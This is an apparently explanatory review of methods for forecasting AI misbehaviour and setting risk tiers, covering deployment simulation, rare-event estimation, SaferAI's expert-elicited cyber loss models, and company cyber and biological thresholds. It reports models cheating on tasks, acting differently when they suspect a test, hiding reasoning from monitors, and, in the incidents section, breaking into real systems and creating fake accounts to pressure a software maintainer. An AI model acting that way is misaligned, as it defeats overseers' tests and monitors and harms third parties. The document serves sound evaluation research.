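A forecast can fail because users start asking different things or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the replay used the messages users had actually sent to that model, any remaining error had to come from the simulation or from chance.

Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect simulation, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a faulty simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the real product's. They have since fixed this, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix was enough.

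Misbehaviour rates also change while a model is in use, so a forecast that is accurate in the second week can be wrong by the tenth. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time on the market than between that model and the next. OpenAI changes its models' standing instructions after release, which may explain part of this variation.

The results cover only part of what OpenAI's models do. The sample left out business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, and conversations with attached files. It also included only users who let the company use their data to improve its models.

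### Behaviours too rare to appear

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. They based this limit on the size of the sample they checked after release, about 700,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times in the sample on average, with a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours, so the chance of missing at least one this way was at most 5 per cent.

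The audit found nothing new, which fits the prediction. But the calculation assumes that the audit detects every behaviour that appears at least 10 times. The only evidence for this is that the team's retrospective audit of a simulation of GPT-5.1 found calculator hacking, which was new in that model. One success in one attempt is compatible with any detection rate above about 5 per cent.

OpenAI says the method can't measure rates below 1 in 200,000 messages for behaviours that the graders already track. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, yet it would happen about 100 times a day in a service that handled a billion conversations daily. OpenAI therefore still uses deliberately difficult tests alongside the simulation.

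### AI agents and public conversations

Simulation is harder for agents, which use tools to read files, run programs and send messages. Giving an unreleased model access to real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model generate the tools' responses instead. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and examples of past responses.

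They then showed another model pairs of real and simulated records and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated record 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulation lacked this extra information, and 49.5 per cent of the time when the simulation had all of it. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that the model could not tell them apart. GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rates were also close to its real ones. These results make the simulation more credible, but simulating a model already in use is easier than forecasting the behaviour of one that nobody has used yet.

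Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the company also tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations, and their forecasts had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9 per cent of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

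Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and real rates across five models. Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents than for the rest. This is a serious weakness because an agent can do damage directly, while a chatbot's reply usually has to persuade or help somebody first.

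Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies by how often they misbehaved. The ranking almost matched one from Petri, a tool that uses invented scenarios to look for dangerous behaviour such as deceiving overseers. This could mean that ordinary conversations show how a model would act when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common, minor faults, in which case the match is only weak evidence about serious ones.

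### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. A language model's replies vary, so the same query may get a safe reply on one try and a harmful one on another. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. This is more informative than a single pass or fail, because a query with a 1-in-1,000 chance looks safe on almost every try, yet is riskier than one with a 1-in-a-million chance.

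The riskiest queries matter most, and a larger set of queries usually contains riskier ones. To predict how much riskier, Jones and colleagues convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

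In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75:

| Number of queries | Expected risk of the worst query | −log₁₀ p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 180 | 2.25 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 50 | 1.69 | Forecast |

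Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Overall, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000.

A factor of ten either way is a wide margin, and some forecasts still fell far outside it. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If this was calculated over the same forecasts as the 72 per cent success rate, the forecasts outside the margin must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 or so on average. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so the straight line was at least the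 safer choice.

As with extrapolation from near-crashes to crashes, a few extreme observations determine the forecast. The method also assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same source. This held in the experiments, where a language model wrote both sets, but attackers change their approach when one fails. The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and Jones and colleagues never compared them with real use. Deployment simulation has passed a more realistic test, though for much more common behaviours.

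### Measuring rare replies to one query

Measuring a query's elicitation probability by repeated sampling can take thousands of replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on 313 harmful requests. When asked once, each model gave harmful replies to 1.6 per cent of the requests. After 10,000 tries per request, the share that had drawn at least one harmful reply was 74 per cent for one model and 64 per cent for the other.

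Angell and colleagues reduce the amount of sampling needed by using importance sampling, an established way to study rare events. They sample from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each reply to correct for the difference. Suppose the real model misbehaves once in 10,000 replies and the copy once in 10. In 500 replies, the real model would probably not misbehave at all, but the copy would do so about 50 times. If the real model is on average a thousand times less likely to produce those 50 replies, the weighted estimate is 1 in 10,000.

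In tests by Angell and colleagues, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can underestimate the risk if the copy rarely makes the same mistakes as the real model. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the risk of another.

Choosing between such estimates requires a way to score them. Suppose the true chance is 1 in a million. By squared error, an estimate of zero scores 81 times better than an estimate of 1 in 100,000, although zero is the more dangerous mistake. Logarithmic scores have the opposite problem, because they give an estimate of zero an infinite penalty.

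Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite for an estimate of zero and lets the assessor choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimating a risk than overestimating it. It is a proper scoring rule, so an assessor gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate. In tests on very small models, the best estimation method depended on the relative penalty chosen, so an assessor should set it before seeing how the methods perform.

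Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a guaranteed lower limit on the chance that a model gives a harmful reply to a query. If a test finds no harmful replies, an ordinary confidence interval has a lower limit of zero. But a language model assigns an exact probability to every possible reply, so Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful replies and add up their probabilities. The total can't exceed the true chance of harm. This method can prove that a model is too risky for a tier, but not that it is safe enough, which would require an upper limit. Each result also covers only one query and depends on a classifier to decide what counts as harmful.

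### Models that suspect a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend.

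A model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly reduce what a test proves. Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 tests and misbehaves in 10 of the 1,000. The overall rate is 1 per cent. But if all 10 failures happened in the 40 tests where it suspected nothing, the rate in those tests is 25 per cent, which may be the better guide to real use. Even with no failures in those 40 tests, we could only rule out a rate above about 7.5 per cent, using the rule of three.

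Models don't always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so a test can overstate a risk as well as understate it. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and the correct purpose and a false one moved the results in opposite directions.

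Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 could complete a task by cheating. It cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when told at the start that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed when it was told the same thing, falling from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used one task and took only a few days, so larger experiments of the same kind would be worth running.

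*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that, in Anthropic's own assessment, awareness of a test influenced a real choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit records, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within months.

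Deployment simulation largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests because it replays real conversations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it recognised at least 98.9 per cent of ordinary ones. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests, so it apparently couldn't distinguish the two. But researchers can only replay situations that have already happened. To see what a model would do with a chance to escape human control, they have to invent the situation, which the model is more likely to recognise as a test.

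The graders could also become less reliable, because for several kinds of dishonesty they read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes how much models can now work out without writing anything down. Without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in real use.

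If models hid dishonest reasoning, the same graders would miss it both before and after release. The forecast would match the rate measured after release almost perfectly, but both would be too low. The only way to detect this error is to check the graders against something else, such as a sample of conversations that people investigate in detail.

### From a bad reply to harm

Harm depends on how serious bad replies are as well as how often they occur, so even a perfect forecast of their frequency wouldn't predict harm. Calculator hacking had the largest forecasting error, but it mostly wastes a search and misleads the user about where a number came from. Help with violent wrongdoing was less than half as common in GPT-5.4's replies but could do far more harm.

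To estimate injuries from such replies, an analyst would need at least three more probabilities: that the user means to act, that the reply helps, and that nobody stops the attempt. If each could be between 0.1 and 10 per cent, the chance that a reply leads to an injury could be between 1 in a billion and 1 in 1,000. A 1.5-fold error in the rate of replies would add little to that millionfold uncertainty.

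Whether an AI agent's bad action causes harm may depend on a computer's settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told that the tests were simulations with no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the real internet.

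Anthropic's search for these cases also shows how much the incident rate depends on the choice of exposure. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have had internet access and found three incidents, or 1 in 47,000. That scan left out a set of records that contained a fourth. The company then searched 481 million records of many kinds and found only the same four, or 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because in most of those records the model had no opportunity to break into anything.

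AISI had a similar incident in July 2026. During a hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted, so a record of harm alone would omit the case. It should be counted, as reactor precursors are, because the model misbehaved and something else prevented the damage.

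The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, so its behaviour might not show how it would treat real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations and found that the model's reasons for this belief were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

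## Cyber risk models built on expert estimates

Some researchers ask experts to estimate the probabilities that link an AI model's behaviour to real losses when no log contains them. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has done this in detail for cyberattacks. Its risk models start from an AI system's score on a hacking benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and estimate how much attackers using that system would cost their victims in a year.

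### From a benchmark score to annual losses

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine scenarios. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, target and attack. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to state agencies stealing secrets, and include ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure.

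In every scenario, the expected annual loss is the product of four factors. This example uses invented numbers:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 | 30% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 | 25% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 20% |
| Expected annual loss | $20 million | $58.5 million | 193% |

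No factor rises by more than half, but the loss nearly triples.

Murray and colleagues estimated the baseline (the column without AI) from crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases. A specialist reviewed each scenario. For the column with AI, the researchers showed experts a benchmark task and asked them to assume it was the hardest one the AI could solve. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Repeating the question with harder tasks links each factor to a score.

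An attack has several steps and fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step. The model combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. Here the benchmark score feeds into the factors, which feed into the loss. Because experts give ranges as well as best guesses, a computer runs the network many times. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. The spread of the results reflects both the experts' uncertainty and their disagreements.

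### What the nine models found

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, for which each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model to simulate the experts.

Expected losses with the best AI systems of October 2025 were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing had the largest increase. Losses were significantly higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor was the main cause across all the scenarios.

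The uncertainty is very large. In the ransomware scenario, the increase in losses implied by the human estimates could be more than ten times the increase implied by the simulated experts' estimates. A minority of very high values pulled the human average above the middle half of the simulated outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce losses. The simulated experts gave some reasons for this, such as AI tools misleading skilled attackers, but part of the effect may come from how the model turns ranges into averages. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average even if the most likely value stays the same. For quantities such as damage, the model calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely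 + highest)/6. If the baseline damage ranges from almost nothing to $100 million, with $1 million most likely, the average is $17.3 million. Lowering only the maximum, to $10 million, reduces the average to $2.3 million.

### How errors grow along a chain

If an attack has five steps and each has a 0.2 chance of success, the whole attack has a 0.00032 chance. Doubling the chance at each step to 0.4 raises the total to 0.01024, which is 32 times as high. An error that looks tolerable at each step can therefore move the result by more than one tier when each tier covers a tenfold range.

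Independent errors partly cancel. If each of the five estimates is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But if the experts underestimate every step by a factor of two for the same reason, such as not having used the newest AI systems, the product is 32 times too low. SaferAI draws each whole run from one expert, which preserves differences between optimists and pessimists but can't reveal a mistake that all the experts share.

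Success at one step may also be correlated with success at the others. Suppose half of attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 35 per cent of the time, while the rest succeed 5 per cent of the time. The average success rate at each step is still 20 per cent, but the chance of completing all five is 0.0026, about eight times what it would be if the steps were independent.

SaferAI correctly asks experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. In this example, the correct answers rise from 20 per cent for the first step to 31 per cent for the second and almost 35 per cent by the fourth, because most unskilled attackers drop out along the way. Few people are likely to make that adjustment without help.

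In a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume their inputs are independent. They consider this assumption rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. But modelling how the inputs depend on each other takes a lot of work. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and each pair might need another uncertain estimate.

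### Delphi and IDEA

The usual way to collect expert estimates is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts first make separate estimates and write down their reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds until they converge. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) puts the usual time for three rounds at three to four months. A major American study of five nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years.

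SaferAI used a variant called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert studies the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The group then discusses the answers to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, but the experts don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analysts combine these second estimates mathematically.

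*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour pilot in which a small panel of experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to succeed at creating malware with AI. The experts were given a baseline of 25 per cent without AI. They estimated 30 to 35 per cent with the AI systems of the time, and 40 to 65 per cent with a system that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks.

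The panel worked in two groups with identical materials, and Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the groups' answers differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. If one group estimated 30 per cent for each of five steps in an attack and the other estimated 47 per cent, their estimates for the whole attack would differ about ninefold.

Experts can misunderstand what they are asked even when the procedure is careful. The pilot's organisers discarded answers from two experts who had misread the question. In the later ransomware study, one expert put an AI-assisted factor at a third of its baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, however hard. A SaferAI author concedes in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that relying on just two benchmarks is probably the main limitation, and says some experts thought the task they were shown had little to do with the attack step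 they had to estimate.

### Testing the experts first

Analysts can also test experts before trusting them. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which analysts mix the real questions with others whose answers they know but the experts don't. About nine in ten of these answers should fall inside a well-calibrated expert's 90 per cent intervals.

| Answers caught by ten intervals | Chance that a well-calibrated expert would catch so few |
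|---|---|
| 9 | 65% |
| 8 | 26% |
| 7 | 7% |
| 6 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.16% |

In Cooke's full method, experts answer each question with three values, which they think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values. The calibration score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would deviate from those shares by at least as much as this expert did. Analysts multiply it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, to get the expert's weight. Experts below a cut-off get no weight.

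This scoring is harsh for a test of ten questions. If the weights followed the table and all the ranges were equally narrow, an expert whose ranges contained nine of the answers would get about 400 times the weight of one whose ranges contained five. That difference may be deserved, but an expert with seven would also get little more than a quarter of the weight of one with eight, and one unlucky question could separate them.

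Expert weights chosen to fit one set of questions may therefore do worse on another. In 2008, Robert Clemen tested this on 14 studies by setting the weights without some of the questions and then scoring them on those questions. He found no clear advantage over weighting all experts equally. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 later studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them on the questions used to set the weights. When they set the weights with about 80 per cent of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights did better in 26. That is good evidence for the method, but the score combined calibration with how narrow the estimated ranges were. On calibration alone, equal weights did better on the new questions.

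I would be a poor trade for a catastrophic risk tier to accept worse calibration in return for narrower ranges.

 

SaferAI weights its experts equally and didn't test them this way. It did check whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as might be reasonable when most colleagues disagree. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This is some evidence of each expert's self-awareness, but not of accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong. Cooke's test would add evidence of accuracy because it can use questions with known answers, such as ones about last quarter's attacks, though someone who does well on them may still misjudge what future AI will change.

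### Averaging estimates that are far apart

How analysts average expert estimates can affect the result more than which experts they choose. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. The arithmetic mean is about 0.5 per cent, while the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is about 0.03 per cent. If a risk tier starts at 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent, the system falls in that tier only if analysts use the arithmetic mean.

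The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the two experts is right and each is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are guessing the same number with some error and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. In forecasting tournaments, averages on a logarithmic scale have often beaten arithmetic averages, but tournament questions rarely involve probabilities as small as 1 in 100,000.

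The arithmetic and geometric means also have different weaknesses. If nine experts say 1 in 100,000 and one says 1 in 100, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from one expert's estimate. The geometric mean is 1 in 50,000, so the high estimate has little effect even though it might be right. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

SaferAI's simulation amounts to arithmetic pooling because it picks experts at random with equal chances. If eight experts expected annual losses of $1 billion and a ninth expected $100 billion, the mean would be $12 billion, 12 times what eight of the nine expected. A developer could publish both averages and each expert's estimate so that readers can see whether the tier depends on which average is used.

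### Language models as experts

Simulated experts make it practical to fill in a model with thousands of inputs. SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 imitate experts from five professional backgrounds. In the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70 per cent too low, the expected loss would be too low by a factor of 37.

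Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's benchmark score, showed the panel the other systems' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. For two leading models, the estimates had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.98 with the true scores across three benchmarks, and an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

This is a good result, but the task was fairly easy because the panel could place the hidden system among similar ones. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden system was better than every system shown, and risk models constantly have to extrapolate in this way. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the truth only 39 to 80 per cent of the time. The experts were therefore overconfident if the ranges are read as 90 per cent intervals, though Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them that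 way.

Five simulated experts also provide fewer than five independent opinions when they all run on the same model. After one round of discussion, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by only 0.5 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.4 points. A panel using models from several companies would give a better idea of the real uncertainty.

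One advantage of simulated experts is that analysts can quickly find and correct their misunderstandings. In a rerun of the ransomware study, most simulated experts gave ransom estimates that were far too low. The instructions listed a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and a payment of $550,000, and the models multiplied the two even though the question asked only about the payment. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one model's answers came within 6 per cent of the human median.

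Jackson and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the method is circular, because the models estimating the risk belong to the same family as the systems being assessed. Both may share blind spots from their training data, and a more capable model that recognised the purpose of the questions might bias its answers. Agreement with human experts is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the experts' accuracy is also unknown. A record of correct forecasts about attacks that happened after the models' training ended would be stronger evidence.

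### A network for setting thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to combine evidence about AI, attackers and defences, estimate the chance that a system has crossed a threshold, and update that estimate as new evidence arrives. SaferAI's networks instead model one attack scenario through to its cost.

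Suppose analysts start with a 20 per cent chance that a system is over the threshold. It then passes a hacking test that 80 per cent of systems over the threshold and 30 per cent of other systems would pass. The chance rises to (0.2 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 40 per cent. Passing a second, independent test with the same pass rates would raise it to 64 per cent. If the second test has the same flaws as the first, the chance should stay near 40 per cent.

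Data can gradually replace opinion in such a network. Analysts might treat an expert's estimate of 30 per cent as 6 successes in 20 attempts. If they later record 8 successes in 80 real attempts, the estimate falls to 14 in 100, or 14 per cent. Jackson and colleagues suggest using the expert's own confidence to set how many attempts the original estimate counts as, which is 20 here. This is risky because some of SaferAI's experts judged their own confidence poorly.

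The paper uses phishing as an example and doesn't propose a definitive threshold. A large network would be hard to fill in, because a variable with five yes-or-no inputs needs 32 probabilities and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

### Company thresholds for cyber risk

AI companies' own thresholds contain almost no probabilities. The first four rows below come from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which compared company policies in July 2026. The other rows come from a January 2026 review by Jackson and colleagues.

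| Company and tier | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks given only a broad goal |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
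| Anthropic | No cyber threshold since February 2026 |
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled attacker material help in finding valuable flaws and automating their use |
| Meta | Enable listed outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company |
| Magic | Cut an expert attacker's costs for certain tasks at least tenfold |

Magic's tenfold reduction is one of the few numerical thresholds. OpenAI proposed a threshold based on more than doubling an operator's productivity but later dropped it.

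In April 2026, differences in wording affected how companies classified their models. An attack on AISI's simulated company network takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview.

Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, that any model that can complete this exercise should have stronger safeguards. To guard against a lucky result, they require the lower confidence limit on the success rate to be above zero. But with the formula they chose, one success always puts the limit above zero, so a single lucky success is enough to meet the requirement. The rule can also miss capable models, because a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten attempts.

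### Choosing a baseline

To express thresholds as expected harm, Anterola and colleagues needed a figure for the damage cybercrime causes without AI. They used the estimate of about $500 billion a year from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* divides this into about $200 billion in individuals' direct losses, $200 billion in businesses' losses and response costs, and $100 billion in extra spending on defence. The 90 per cent interval for the total is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

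By contrast, Americans and others reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The global figure is thirty times as large, but it also includes defence spending. Without that spending, it falls to $400 billion. If the US accounts for the same share of losses as it does of the world economy, roughly a quarter, its losses would be about $100 billion, or six times the reported sum. Underreporting could explain a gap of that size.

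Other estimates differ even more. UNICRI's *Tracking the unseen* (2026) cites $442 billion in losses from scams alone, more than twice GovAI's figure for all individuals' direct losses. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats its prediction that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion in 2025, which includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

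Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of a catastrophe, and work out how far a company would have to restrict access to stay below it. Their results scale with the baseline:

| Baseline | Added harm per year | Exposure allowed, as a share of public access |
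|---|---|---|
| $16.6 billion | $2.3 billion | 44% |
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $136 billion | 0.7% |
| $10.5 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 0.07% |

Public access exceeds the limit in every row, but the limit is easy to exceed. With a $500 billion baseline, AI would only have to increase cybercrime by 0.2 per cent to add $1 billion, and a good translation program might do that. California's $1 billion also refers to a single incident, while 73 per cent of the $67.9 billion comes from low-skilled attackers committing many small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, describe their estimates of AI's effects as their own illustrative assumptions, and leave out any benefit to defenders.

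### Ways to test the models

Total yearly losses are uncertain by hundreds of billions of dollars, so an extra $1 billion would be undetectable. Yearly losses can therefore test only predictions of large increases, so the participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop looked for partial tests.

Backtesting means giving a model the conditions of an earlier period and comparing its output with what happened. The workshop participants thought this would be difficult because damage estimates differ between sources, and lists of software flaws usually don't record whether an attacker used AI. As AI becomes routine, fewer attacks without it will be available as a baseline.

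In a sensitivity analysis, analysts change one input at a time to see how much the result changes. This can show where better data would help most, but a model whose results barely change can still be wrong. The method also has limited use when a model simply multiplies its inputs, because doubling any input doubles the result.

Randomised trials can test individual steps of an attack by giving some participants an AI system and others none. If the experts think AI raises success at a step from 25 to 40 per cent, a trial would need about 150 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For a rise from 25 to 30 per cent, it would need about 1,250 in each group. Such trials could correct the worst estimates, but they can't recruit state hackers or test AI systems that don't exist yet.

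None of these methods covers the most severe attacks. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* describes a catastrophic attack on the American power grid that would cause 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, which their experts' ranges may not capture.

Nobody appears to have scored these models against the rise in AI-assisted attacks in 2026, though it is an obvious opportunity to do so. The rise is hard to measure, since Google's and VulnCheck's figures are so far apart. The results would also be hard to interpret, because SaferAI's models assume that every attacker has unrestricted AI and that defenders don't adapt. Lower losses than predicted could therefore mean that the experts were wrong, that attackers were slow to adopt AI, or that defences improved.

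AI has also improved substantially since the experts were surveyed. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* uses estimates that experts and forecasters gave in 2025, before Claude Mythos existed. By July 2026, AI systems could solve about 93 per cent of Cybench, compared with 55 per cent when SaferAI ran its simulations. SaferAI made estimates for a hypothetical system that could solve the whole benchmark. AI systems are now near that score, so some of those estimates are close to being testable.

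The simplest test would check whether the types of attack with the largest predicted increases grew the most, ignoring dollar amounts. With nine scenarios, the rank correlation would have to be at least about 0.7 to be statistically significant. Losses from ransomware at small companies could also help show whether the human or the simulated experts were closer. Their predictions for these losses may differ more than tenfold, so even rough data on losses and on attackers' use of AI might be enough.

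## Biological capability thresholds, expert forecasts and uplift trials

There is no known case of anyone causing an epidemic with AI's help, so biological risk tiers can't be calibrated against outcomes, whereas cyber risk modellers have new losses to count every year. AI companies have set biological thresholds anyway, and they already treat some models as having reached them. Researchers have tried to check the reasoning behind those decisions with expert forecasts and with trials of whether AI helps people do biology.

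### The thresholds and their wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI also has two and Google DeepMind has one, according to the comparison by Anterola and colleagues.

| Company | Lower threshold: the model can | Upper threshold: the model can |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19 |
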